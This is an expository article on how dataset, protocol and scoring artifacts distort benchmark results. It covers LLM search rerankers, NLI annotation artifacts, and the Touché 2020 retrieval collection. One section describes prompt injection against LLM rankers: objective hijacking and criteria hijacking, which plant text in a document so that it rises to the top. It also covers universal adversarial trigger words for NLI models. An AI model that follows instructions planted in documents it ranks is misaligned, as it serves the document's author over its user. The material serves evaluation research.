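# Dataset Artifacts and Apparent Vulnerability in Language Model Benchmarks

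## How language models rank documents and what a dataset artifact is

A dataset artifact is a property of test data that changes the measured result but is unrelated to the ability or weakness under test. Artifacts matter whenever a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) indicates that a large language model, or LLM, is easy to manipulate. The model may really be easy to manipulate, or the test documents may have been unusually short, human assessors may have mislabelled some of them, or the researchers may have left out trials that would have lowered the figure. These explanations call for different remedies, and we can't tell them apart from a single percentage.

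Search is a good setting for studying this problem. Researchers now use language models to rank search results, and a few sentences planted in one document can sometimes move it to the top. Other researchers have also counted flaws in the public data used to test this.

### From query to ranked list

A search system that uses a language model usually works in two stages. The first stage must be fast because it covers the whole collection. A common choice is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores each document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. A reranker then reads the texts BM25 shortlisted and puts them in a better order. An LLM ranker is a large language model that does this reranking in response to a prompt, often with no special training for it. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, for example, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026)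 used BM25 to pick 1,000 passages for each query and gave the top 100 to the language model. Reranking 100 candidates is something of a convention. *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021) describes a yearly search evaluation in which the organisers supplied 100 candidates per query so that every participant had the same starting point.

Reranking improves search results considerably. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, measured 0.493 for BM25 alone and an average of 0.673 after nine open-weight models had reordered the same candidates by one standard method. But the language model receives only the documents that BM25 shortlists, so text written into a document to manipulate the reranker can work only if BM25 shortlists that document first.

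*Beyond Reproducibility* (Podolak, Janićijević et al., 2025) compares four ways to prompt a language model to rank documents. In pointwise ranking, the model sees one document at a time and answers whether it is relevant, and the system sorts the documents by the probability of a "yes". This requires access to the model's output probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Research on manipulating rankings has focused on pairwise, setwise and listwise ranking, where the model compares documents within a single prompt.

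In pairwise ranking, the model chooses between two documents. Comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 4,950 questions, or twice as many if the researcher presents each pair in both orders to cancel out a preference for the document shown first.

In setwise ranking, the model picks the most relevant document from a small set, typically three or four, and a sorting algorithm combines these choices into a ranking. With heapsort, the candidates form a tree in which every parent ranks above its children. The system removes the top document, reorders the tree, and repeats until it has enough results. Li and colleagues counted about 123 model calls per query to find the top ten of 100 documents this way, compared with 448 using the simpler bubblesort.

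In listwise ranking, the model writes out the full order of the documents. If the list is too long for the model's input, the system slides a window along it and reorders a few documents at a time. Podolak and colleagues describe a version for models limited to 512 tokens (word fragments), with a window of four documents. Input limits have since grown. Li and colleagues show the model all the remaining candidates in each call and ask for the best and the worst, which orders 100 passages in 50 calls.

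More can also go wrong with a listwise answer than a pairwise one, because a pairwise answer is a single letter, while a listwise answer has to name every document once in an agreed format. When Li and colleagues' software cannot parse an answer, it retries up to three times and then falls back on BM25's order. A working search engine needs a rule like this, but attack experiments usually exclude unparseable answers instead, which can change the result substantially.

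### Test collections and relevance grades

Researchers measure the quality of a ranking with a test collection, which consists of documents, queries, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to which queries. Much of the work on LLM rankers relies on the Deep Learning track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST runs. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) reports that the track's passage collection contains 8.8 million passages. The track had only 43 test queries in 2019 and 54 in 2020, so one odd query in the 2019 set has more than 2% of the weight in any average over that set.

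The passages come from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset built from real queries to the Bing search engine. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* that Bing returned up to ten passages for each of a million queries, and that these passages together became the collection. Until 2022 the test queries came from the same million, so the collection already held Bing's best results for them where these were available. The organisers also chose queries for which an annotator had marked one of those results as an answer, whereas in real search there is no guarantee that the collection contains an answer.

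Nobody can grade 8.8 million passages for every query, so NIST uses pooling, in which assessors grade only the top results of many competing systems. In the Deep Learning track, they grade passages on a four-point scale. A passage earns 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, 2 if it has some answer that is unclear or buried in other material, 1 if it seems related but does not answer the query, and 0 if it has nothing to do with the query. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports that, in past pools, 64% of passages received grade 0, 17% grade 1, 13% grade 2 and 6% grade 3. It also reports that many of the grade 0 passages share words or a general topic with the query.

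Grade 1 has different meanings in two tasks of the same track. NIST's *TREC 2019* page says that, for measures that need a yes-or-no judgment, a passage at grade 1 is "actually NOT Relevant", whereas a whole document at grade 1 counts as relevant.

### Prompt injection

An LLM ranker receives its user's instructions and the candidate documents as one stream of text, so anyone who writes a candidate document can include sentences addressed to the model. Prompt injection occurs when the model follows instructions hidden in text it is only meant to read, as if they came from its user.

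In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built two injections against rankers. Objective hijacking replaces the ranking task with an easier one whose answer is the attacker's document. Criteria hijacking keeps the task but redefines "relevant" so that the attacker's document fits best. Only objective hijacking requires some knowledge of how the ranking question is posed, because the substitute task has to yield an answer in the right form.

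A typical experiment runs each trial twice, first with clean documents and then with the injection added to a document the model did not choose the first time. The attack succeeds if the model now puts that document first. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of valid attacked trials, which are those whose output the software could read as a choice or a ranking.

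### A worked example

For example, the query "what causes tides" might have four candidate passages. Passage A explains the pull of the Moon and the Sun (grade 3). Passage B mentions the Moon's gravity in the middle of an article on fishing (grade 2). Passage C is a tide table for a harbour (grade 1). Passage D advertises a laundry detergent called Tide (grade 0), which BM25 retrieved because of the shared word.

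The usual measure of ranking quality is nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each passage contributes its grade divided by a number that grows with its position, so that relevant passages count for most near the top:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the grade of the passage at position $i$. Dividing DCG by its value for the best possible order gives nDCG, a score from 0 to 1, and nDCG@10 counts only the first ten positions. Suppose the model ranks the clean passages perfectly, and an injection in D then moves D to the top.

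| Position | Divisor | Clean ranking | Contribution | Attacked ranking | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | A (3) | 3.00 | D (0) | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.585 | B (2) | 1.26 | A (3) | 1.89 |
| 3 | 2.000 | C (1) | 0.50 | B (2) | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.322 | D (0) | 0.00 | C (1) | 0.43 |
| DCG | | | 4.76 | | 3.32 |
| nDCG | | | 1.00 | | 0.70 |

The attack lowers nDCG by 0.30. (Some software uses $2^{g}-1$ in place of the grade, which gives high grades more weight; the attacked ranking then scores 0.68.) If the attacker had promoted B above A instead, nDCG would have fallen only to 0.92. Each attack counts as one success, so a success rate alone is a poor guide to how much an attack harms a searcher.

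Now suppose the researcher runs eight attacked trials. The attacked passage wins in four and loses in two, and the model's output is unreadable in the other two. The attack success rate leaves out the unreadable trials, so it is four out of six, or 67%. Over all eight trials, the rate would be 50% if both unreadable answers hid failures and 75% if both hid successes. Two exclusions therefore create a 25-point range, and for a model that rarely answers in the right format, the range can cover nearly the whole scale. If every trial is excluded, the rate is undefined. Yin and colleagues list a success rate of 0% for models that produced no valid listwise rankings even without an attack, but a perfectly resistant model would also score 0%.

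### Four explanations of a high success rate

Suppose a published attack succeeds in 90% of trials. The simplest explanation is that the model is vulnerable to it. Qian and colleagues favour this explanation of their own results, arguing that language models do not reliably separate the text they are judging from the instructions they are following. If they are right, the success rate should stay high when other researchers use different documents, procedures and scorers.

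A dataset artifact is a result caused by the documents, queries or judgments in a dataset. Qian and colleagues list "dataset artifacts" among the explanations they reject, but their main text does not define the term, which could loosely cover almost any flaw in an experiment. The narrow definition is more useful because we can derive a prediction from it. If short passages are inflating the rate, longer passages should lower it when the model, attack and scoring stay the same.

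Whether a property is an artifact also depends on the claim. Passage length is not an artifact if the claim is only that a model is easy to manipulate on 50-word passages. It becomes a concern when the claim is about the model in general, or about a search engine whose pages run to thousands of words.

A protocol artifact is a result produced by how researchers run the test, even when the data and scorer are sound. Researchers choose which documents to attack, how many to attack, and whether to include BM25. When Yin and colleagues measured damage to whole rankings, they put the injection into the candidates that assessors had graded 0, and they acknowledge that an attacker would seldom have the knowledge or access to do this. This choice greatly affects nDCG. One promoted advertisement lowered it by 0.30 in the tide example, but ten could fill the first page and reduce nDCG@10 to zero. A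 missing comparison can also mislead. If any inserted sentence, even a harmless one, would have changed the model's choice in some trials, researchers who don't test a harmless insertion will attribute those changes to the attack.

The last candidate is a scoring artifact, which comes from how researchers parse, exclude or judge the outputs. A 90% success rate might mean nine successes among ten readable answers, with ninety unreadable answers excluded. The software might also search the output for the attacked document's label and record a success even when the model named the document only to reject it.

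Several of these explanations can apply to the same result. For example, a model may follow injections in six out of ten trials under fair conditions, while short passages and a generous scorer push the measured rate higher. The model is then vulnerable, and the result is also partly an artifact. Researchers can test how much of the measured rate remains after they remove each cause.

### How ranking data can mislead

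Document length is the simplest case. A 50-word injection makes up half of the combined text when added to a 50-word passage, but only about a seventh when added to a 290-word document. If a larger share makes an injection more effective, a dataset of short passages will make every model look easier to manipulate. Yin and colleagues suggest this as one reason success rates differed among their datasets, whose average document lengths ranged from about 50 to about 290 words.

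Relevance grades can be too coarse. Some collections record only "relevant" or "not relevant", so a pair with one document of each kind may be close in relevance or far apart. A small change could plausibly reverse the order of a close pair but not a distant one, so the success rate depends on the mix of close and distant pairs, which the labels do not show. Coarse grades also affect nDCG. In the tide example, promoting B above A lowers nDCG by 0.08 on the four-point scale, but would not change it if the assessors had marked both simply as relevant. Yin and colleagues name the number of grades as another likely influence on their results.

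Missing judgments have done more measurable damage. Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024), in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, point out that standard scoring treats an unjudged document as irrelevant, and that a system's share of unjudged results depends heavily on how the pool was built. A new kind of ranker therefore gets no credit for finding good passages that older systems missed. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, had pairs of language models debate the relevance of unlabelled passages in two popular benchmarks, with humans settling the disagreements. This process found 29,824 relevant passages beyond the 6,976 that the original annotators had marked.

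In *Rank1*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) describe this problem with their own reranker. On the 2019 TREC passages, their largest model scored 66.0 (nDCG@10 times 100), compared with 77.2 for an older model. Assessors had judged 96% of the older model's top-ten results but only 82% of the new one's. The team then graded the unjudged passages themselves and rechecked labels that looked wrong. Of the 78 unjudged passages in their largest model's top tens, 69 were relevant. Some existing labels were also wrong, including a 0 for a passage that plainly describes a spruce, which is what the query asked for. With the new judgments, their model scored 80.1 and the older one 76.9. The exact gap deserves caution because the people who built the model also did the grading, and they revisited only passages that counted against one of the models. Still, it is hard to doubt that the original 11-point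 deficit came largely from missing or wrong judgments.

An attack experiment can have the same fault. Suppose passage D in the tide example was an excellent answer mistakenly graded 0. The measured nDCG would drop from 1.00 to 0.70 when D moved to the top. With the correct grade of 3, it would rise from 0.96 to 1.00, because the move improved the ranking.

Near-duplicates can also distort results. If two candidates have the same text, neither is more relevant, and a tiny addition to one may break the tie, which an experiment could then miscount as a successful attack. Repeated passages make a sample look bigger than it is, because many trials test the same comparison. *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022) reports that 460 of 1,570 pooled passages from the second version of MS MARCO had an exact copy in the same pool. *Ragnarök* (2024) reports that removing near-duplicates shrank that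 version's document collection by 8.35%. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) describes a worse case in an older web collection, where 40 of the 47 relevant documents for one topic were near-copies of a single Wikipedia article. For the 2022 track, Craswell and colleagues grouped near-duplicates, had assessors judge one passage per group and copied its grade to the others, which at least keeps the labels consistent. These counts show that the risk is real, but they don't measure it in the 2019 and 2020 tests, which use the first version of MS MARCO.

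Finally, the TREC and MS MARCO data have been public for years, so a language model trained on a large web crawl could have seen the test queries together with their answers. This would normally raise a ranker's scores. Its effect on an attack result is harder to predict, though a model that has memorized the right passage might well keep ranking it highly during an attack and look more robust than it is.

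Evidence of such contamination is hard to establish. Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, wrote 148 queries about events after April 2025 and found scores 5 to 15% lower than on the established benchmarks. But the new queries differ from the old ones in more than their date. For example, they use a three-point grading scale. BM25 offers a rough check because it isn't trained on web text and so can't be contaminated by it. It scored 0.464 on the new queries, 8% below the 0.506 that Yin and colleagues measured for it on the 2019 TREC passages, so a drop of the reported size can occur without memorisation. The new queries have also been public since 2025, so later models may have trained on them.

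### Artifacts in the test and shortcuts in the model

Researchers also use "artifact" for a flaw in training data, and the two senses are easy to confuse. A flaw in the training data can make a model weak, whereas an artifact in the test data only makes it look weaker or stronger than it is. If a superficial feature accompanies the right answer throughout the training examples, the model may learn to rely on that feature, which is then called a shortcut. It will fail where the feature is absent or accompanies a wrong answer. Such a model needs different training, because correcting the test doesn't change what it has learned.

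Titles added to MS MARCO passages could do harm in both ways. Lassance (2023), in *The tale of two MS MARCO*, found that researchers were using two versions of the passage collection, the official one and one with titles added. The titles leak information about which passages are relevant. In testing, they raise the score of any ranker that can exploit them, so it is unfair to compare a ranker tested with titles to one tested without them. In training, a model may learn to depend on the titles, which the official collection lacks.

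Dataset makers usually split one body of data into training and test sets, so a quirk in the training set is likely to appear in the test set too. In MS MARCO, for example, 80% of the queries went into the training set. A model that has learned to use the quirk as a shortcut then scores well on the test, and its weakness goes unnoticed until someone tries it on data without the quirk.

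## Inference data whose labels could be guessed from half the input

The term "annotation artifact" comes from a 2018 finding about natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false (contradiction). The label describes a relation between the two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine it.

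Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this by training fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. On the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 sentence pairs, it chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor that draws on more kinds of text, it scored 53.9% on kinds that appeared in the training data and 52.3% on kinds that did not, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

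Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. It was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and on the other four it gave the most common label every time. The largest gains were on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%) and MultiNLI, the only two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to fit a given label.

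### Where the giveaways came from

For SNLI, crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Workers who did this many times found shortcuts. They could contradict almost any caption by writing that nobody was there or that the person was asleep. They could make a neutral sentence by adding a motive or an adjective, and an entailed one by replacing "dog" with "animal". Gururangan and colleagues think the instructions encouraged some of these habits. The instructions included the example about the two dogs, and "animals", "outdoors" and clauses of purpose all became giveaways.

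Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word $w$ indicates a label $l$ with a simple proportion:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

With three equally common labels, an uninformative word scores about 0.33. In their sample, "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction across 52 hypotheses, and "sleeping" scored 0.88 across 108. Gururangan and colleagues found that length also helped predict the label. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral, while a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailed.

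The individual examples are correct. "Nobody is in the field" contradicts a caption about dogs in a field, and a reviewer who checked the pairs one at a time would have no reason to reject it. The flaw is that some words appear more often with one label than with others, which is only visible across many examples.

High scores also had causes other than giveaway words. Poliak and colleagues found that one dataset, made by swapping words for supposed paraphrases, contained many ungrammatical sentences, and that these tended to be labelled "not entailed". In another dataset, the network could judge hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" without the premise, from general knowledge about experts. Using such knowledge is arguably a legitimate part of understanding language.

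### The partial-input control

These experiments are examples of a partial-input control, which removes information the task is supposed to require and measures how well a model does without it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in roughly these steps:

1. Choose a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the answer, such as the hypothesis.
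2. Delete everything else from the training and test examples.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training examples.
4. Test it on the reduced test examples.

The researcher then compares the score with chance, which for unevenly distributed labels means the share of the most common one.

Prompting an existing large language model with the reduced input takes less computation than training a model on it, but can greatly underestimate how often the labels can be guessed. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, applied the control to multiple-choice tests by hiding the question and showing only the answer options. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options per question, a small language model scored 23% when they prompted it and 41% after they trained it on such options, compared with 10%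 for chance. On GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of an older test called HellaSwag, prompting without the question gives lower scores than on the original, but their trained classifier scored higher, with 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

The choice of measure can also mislead. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures and reports that two language models given only the hypotheses had F1 scores of 21 to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. F1 for a label combines the share of that label's examples a model finds with how often the model is right when it gives that label. If three labels are equally common, a model that always gives the same answer is right a third of the time, but its average F1 is only about 17%. A model might reasonably answer "neutral" to nearly everything without a premise, so these low scores are weak evidence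 that the hypotheses contain no giveaways.

### Easy and hard subsets

Gururangan and colleagues also used a hypothesis-only classifier to split test sets into "easy" examples, which it labeled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They then tested three of the best inference models of the time, all trained on full sentence pairs, on each part. The strongest scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI examples from the kinds of text seen in training, it scored 87.6% on the easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones.

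The gap suggests that much of the models' success came from giveaways. But 72.7% on the hard examples is evidence that the model was using the premise, because the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on them by construction. Later models improved without closing the gap. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found that RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, scored 82.7% on the same hard SNLI examples. They also built a stricter split from phrases that strongly indicate one label, counting an example as hard only if every such phrase in it pointed to a wrong label. RoBERTa scored 98.9% on the easy part of this split and 75.8% on the hard part.

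Gururangan and colleagues explain that deleting the easy examples from a dataset can create new artifacts. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so a model could use it to guess those labels instead. The researchers would rather balance such words across the labels.

### What the control cannot settle

A low score on partial input does not show that a dataset is free of artifacts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the two words together determined the label. For example, A in the premise meant entailment with B in the hypothesis, neutral with D and contradiction with F. Each code word appeared equally often with every label, so a model given only one half can't use the codes to do better than chance, while a model given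 both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

Real data can contain similarly hidden patterns. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise to a hypothesis-only model's input, the model's accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The extra word let it solve 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of them, its only clue to a boy's mood was the word "camera", which presumably helped because children in photo captions often smile at cameras.

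The control can even miss an artifact in the hypotheses it examines. SICK is one of the four datasets on which Poliak and colleagues' network did no better than always guessing the most common label. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on SNLI hypotheses and tested it on SICK and other datasets. They measured how reliably it ranked examples with a label above examples without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.85 on SNLI, 0.63 on SICK, about the same on MultiNLI, and 0.51 on JOCI. Datasets can therefore share an artifact, and a result that holds on both SNLI and MultiNLI may still be due to a shared artifact.

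A high hypothesis-only score shows that a model could have ignored the premise, but not that any model did. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took SNLI examples that a simple model or a hypothesis-only model had answered correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. A model relying on the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, was right on 76 to 90% of the edited examples for five of the six possible label changes. It was right on only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment, so the title's claim that models don't ignore context is a little too strong.

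Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, applied the same idea to language models that judge which step caused an AI agent's run to fail, based on the run's log. In one set of 311 logs, the benchmark's makers had inserted an error into each run by a method that left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so the last step with reasoning was the right answer in 310 of them. Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1's score fell 4 points from 58.8%. Small models that Xu and Gao had fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labels had scored almost 100%, and their scores fell by 31 to 99 points. All the judges could have used the missing reasoning as a clue, but only the fine-tuned ones relied on it heavily.

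Capable models complicate the control further because they can sometimes reconstruct the missing input. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. GPT-5 chose correctly 56% of the time on a grade-school science test. Written reasoning from three of the models showed some shallow tricks, such as picking the messiest number, but more often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the question. On the science test, these guesses matched the real question in 83% of the cases where the answer was right and 9% where it was wrong. Although the researchers could not rule out that some models had memorised the test, a score above chance is no longer sufficient evidence of a flaw in the data.

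### Data written by language models

Language models are cheaper than crowdworkers, but the labels of the inference data they write can be even easier to guess from the hypothesis alone. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on the results scored 86% on Mistral's data, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's, while the same type of classifier scored 72% on the human-written data.

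When the researchers checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs by hand, they agreed with 94% of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI. But the text was repetitive, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a fuller account, reports that ten words are enough to correctly classify more than 60% of the hypotheses from any of the three models. On the human-written data, the same method with ten words barely beats always guessing the most common label. Some of the wording that revealed the labels came directly from the example in the prompt, much as the original instructions seem to have influenced the crowdworkers.

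These models date from 2023, and the researchers deliberately left their output unfiltered, so the exact figures may not apply to a carefully edited dataset. The problem also extends beyond inference data. MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to an older test, MMLU. Without seeing the questions, Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which is about four times chance. Some tools now check for such shortcuts. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has three language models answer each item without its question and takes a majority vote.

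### An attack that exploited the training data

Giveaway words can also make a model easy to manipulate. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for single words that would cause errors when placed in front of any hypothesis. They ran the search on two models trained on SNLI and held out a third model for testing. Each of the five most effective words for entailed pairs cut accuracy on those pairs from about 90% to below 2% on all three models.

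The words their search found were closely associated in SNLI with the wrong label that the models then gave. The researchers also skipped the search and took words strongly associated with contradiction directly from the dataset. When they put these words in front of entailed hypotheses, one model's accuracy fell to between 1 and 4%. Some of the effective words were ordinary nouns and adjectives with no negative meaning, so the errors cannot all be explained by a negation changing the sentence's meaning and making "contradiction" a fair answer.

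This vulnerability was real, because anyone who could add a word to the hypothesis could change the model's answer. The evidence points to an artifact in the training data as the cause. If so, retraining on data where the added words appear equally often with every label should weaken the attack.

The same search method also worked on SQuAD, a dataset in which models find the answer to a question in a paragraph, but word associations explained much less of its success there. For each type of question, Wallace and colleagues built 20 other attacks from words that often appear next to the answers. The best of these did only slightly better than inserting the attacker's chosen answer by itself. The models seemed to look for any phrase of the right type, such as a person's name for a "who" question. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the attacks found by the search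 succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why".

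## Touché 2020, a search test set that made neural rankers look weak

Search researchers faced a similar puzzle with Touché 2020, a test collection of debate arguments. Neural retrieval models compare a query and a document through learned numerical representations, not just shared words. They had overtaken BM25 on most test sets but did worse than BM25 on this one. Unlike the LLM rankers described earlier, which reorder a shortlist, these models search the whole collection. (Researchers have since used the same collection to test injections against LLM rankers.)

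Touché 2020 is part of BEIR, a benchmark that tests retrieval models on many kinds of text without first training them on each kind. It has 49 queries, such as "Should bottled water be banned?", and 382,545 arguments from debating websites. Each argument has a title that states a conclusion and a body that should give reasons for it. BM25's published score was 0.367 (nDCG@10). *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2024) lists 23 neural models that scored between 0.156 and 0.342.

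To find the cause, they compared BM25 with five of these models, without retraining any. TAS-B, Contriever and DRAGON+ are dense models, which turn each document into one fixed-length list of numbers. SPLADEv2 gives learned weights to words, and CITADEL+ keeps several lists of numbers per document.

### What the models retrieved

The researchers began by reading the results. BM25's top ten documents averaged more than 600 words, close to the average for documents that assessors had marked relevant. The neural models' results averaged less than 350 words. Across the six systems, those that returned shorter documents scored lower.

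Many of the short results were useless. For a query about privatizing social security, DRAGON+'s top result was a document whose title repeated the proposal and whose body was the single word "Pass", presumably from a debater skipping a round. The researchers found that documents that had fewer than 20 words and were not labeled relevant made up 51.6% of the top-ten results for TAS-B, 35.9% for Contriever and 26.5% for DRAGON+, but only 4.5% for CITADEL+ and 0.8% for BM25.

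They suspect that when a document contains little besides a title that nearly restates the query, the models find a close match. To test how the models handle length, they joined documents to copies of themselves, which should not make a document less relevant. BM25 scored the longer version at least as high as the original in 99.6% of cases, CITADEL+ in 75.3%, and the dense models in only 35 to 42%. This is evidence of a weakness in the models, because the test doesn't depend on Touché's relevance labels. But repeated documents are artificial, and on pairs of real documents BM25 followed two other rules about length no better than the neural models did.

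### Removing short documents

Next, the researchers removed the titles from all documents and deleted every document whose body had fewer than 20 words. The length rule removed about a fifth of the collection, including 429 of the 2,214 labeled documents. Assessors had marked 382 of those 429 as irrelevant and only 16 as highly relevant, so the rule discarded few useful documents. The researchers chose the 20-word threshold because it gave the best scores on these same queries, which probably exaggerates the improvement slightly.

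Removing short documents raised every neural model's score, but it also raised BM25's, from 0.367 to 0.467. BM25's average lead over the five neural models grew from 0.122 to 0.140. If short documents had been the main reason for the gap, it should have narrowed.

However, BM25's setup complicates this comparison. The researchers indexed titles and bodies as separate fields with equal weight, so a short title counted as much as a long body. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev, 2026) indexed each title and body as one text and measured 0.442 for BM25 on the uncleaned collection. Most of BM25's gain from the cleaning may therefore have come from dropping the separate title field.

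### Judging the unjudged documents

Even after the cleaning, between 51.8% (BM25) and 67.5% (TAS-B) of each system's top ten documents had no relevance label and so counted as irrelevant. The organisers of Touché 2020 had pooled only the top five documents from 12 submitted rankings, and most participants had used word-matching methods.

One unjudged document can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose assessors have judged argument P highly relevant (grade 2) and argument Q relevant (grade 1), but have never seen argument X, which also deserves a 2. System A ranks X first, then P, then Q. System B ranks P first, then Q, then an irrelevant argument, Y. With X counted as irrelevant, A's discounted gain is 0 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 1.76. The best possible order of the known relevant documents gives 2 + 1/1.585 = 2.63, so A's nDCG is 0.67. B achieves that best order, so its nDCG is 1. Once someone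 judges X, A's gain and the best possible gain are both 3.76, so A's nDCG rises to 1 and B's falls to 0.70.

| | System A (X, P, Q) | System B (P, Q, Y) |
|---|---|---|
| X unjudged and counted as irrelevant | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| X judged highly relevant | 1.00 | 0.70 |

A single missing label made the worse system look better. If X had been irrelevant, judging it would not have changed either score.

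Thakur and colleagues hired at least five annotators with debating experience to judge the relevance of the 1,064 unlabelled documents that the six systems had ranked in their top ten. The annotators rated 516 highly relevant, 311 relevant and 237 irrelevant. The table gives the nDCG@10 scores after each step.

| System | Original | Titles and short documents removed | Missing labels added | Original gap to BM25 | Final gap to BM25 |
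|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 | | |
| CITADEL+ | 0.339 | 0.362 | 0.703 | 0.028 | 0.082 |
| SPLADEv2 | 0.272 | 0.326 | 0.679 | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| DRAGON+ | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 | 0.118 | 0.067 |
| Contriever | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.650 | 0.162 | 0.135 |
| TAS-B | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 | 0.205 | 0.103 |

### How much of the gap the data explained

The low scores were mostly a dataset artifact, since BM25's own score more than doubled. But most of the gap between BM25 and the neural models remained, shrinking on average from 0.122 to 0.099, or by about a fifth. TAS-B gained 0.520 over the two steps and BM25 gained 0.418, so TAS-B closed its gap by about 0.10, or half. DRAGON+ closed 43% of its gap and Contriever 17%, while SPLADEv2 and CITADEL+ fell further behind.

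That estimate depends on the original BM25 score, which the separate title field had probably lowered. If we start from Velev's 0.442 instead, the average gap was originally 0.197, and the corrections narrowed it for all five models, removing about half of it on average. Flaws in the data therefore explain between a fifth and a half of the gap, and BM25 still leads every neural model by at least 0.067.

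BM25's remaining lead could be partly an artifact. The annotators' agreement was modest, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also marked 78% of the new documents as relevant, compared with about half of the documents whose older labels survived the cleaning, so they may have been more generous than the original assessors. But generous labels would have helped the neural models most, because more of their results were unjudged. BM25 led anyway, which makes a real weakness in the models more likely. With only 49 queries, the small remaining gap between BM25 and DRAGON+ might not appear with new queries.

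Part of the weakness may come from the models' 512-token input limit, which cuts off long arguments. When Thakur and colleagues replaced only the labelled documents with GPT-3.5 summaries, DRAGON+ and CITADEL+ improved substantially and BM25 got worse. But a model that favours the style of the summaries would also retrieve more labelled documents, and its score could rise for that reason alone.

### Newer models on the same collection

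BM25 still has the highest score on the uncleaned collection. Among the 33 systems Velev tested, BM25 scored 0.442 and the two best neural retrievers scored 0.369 and 0.362. NV-Embed-v2, which scored 0.362, averages 0.612 across BEIR, compared with 0.427 for BM25. The missing labels affect these newer models as well as the older ones, so their real deficit is unknown.

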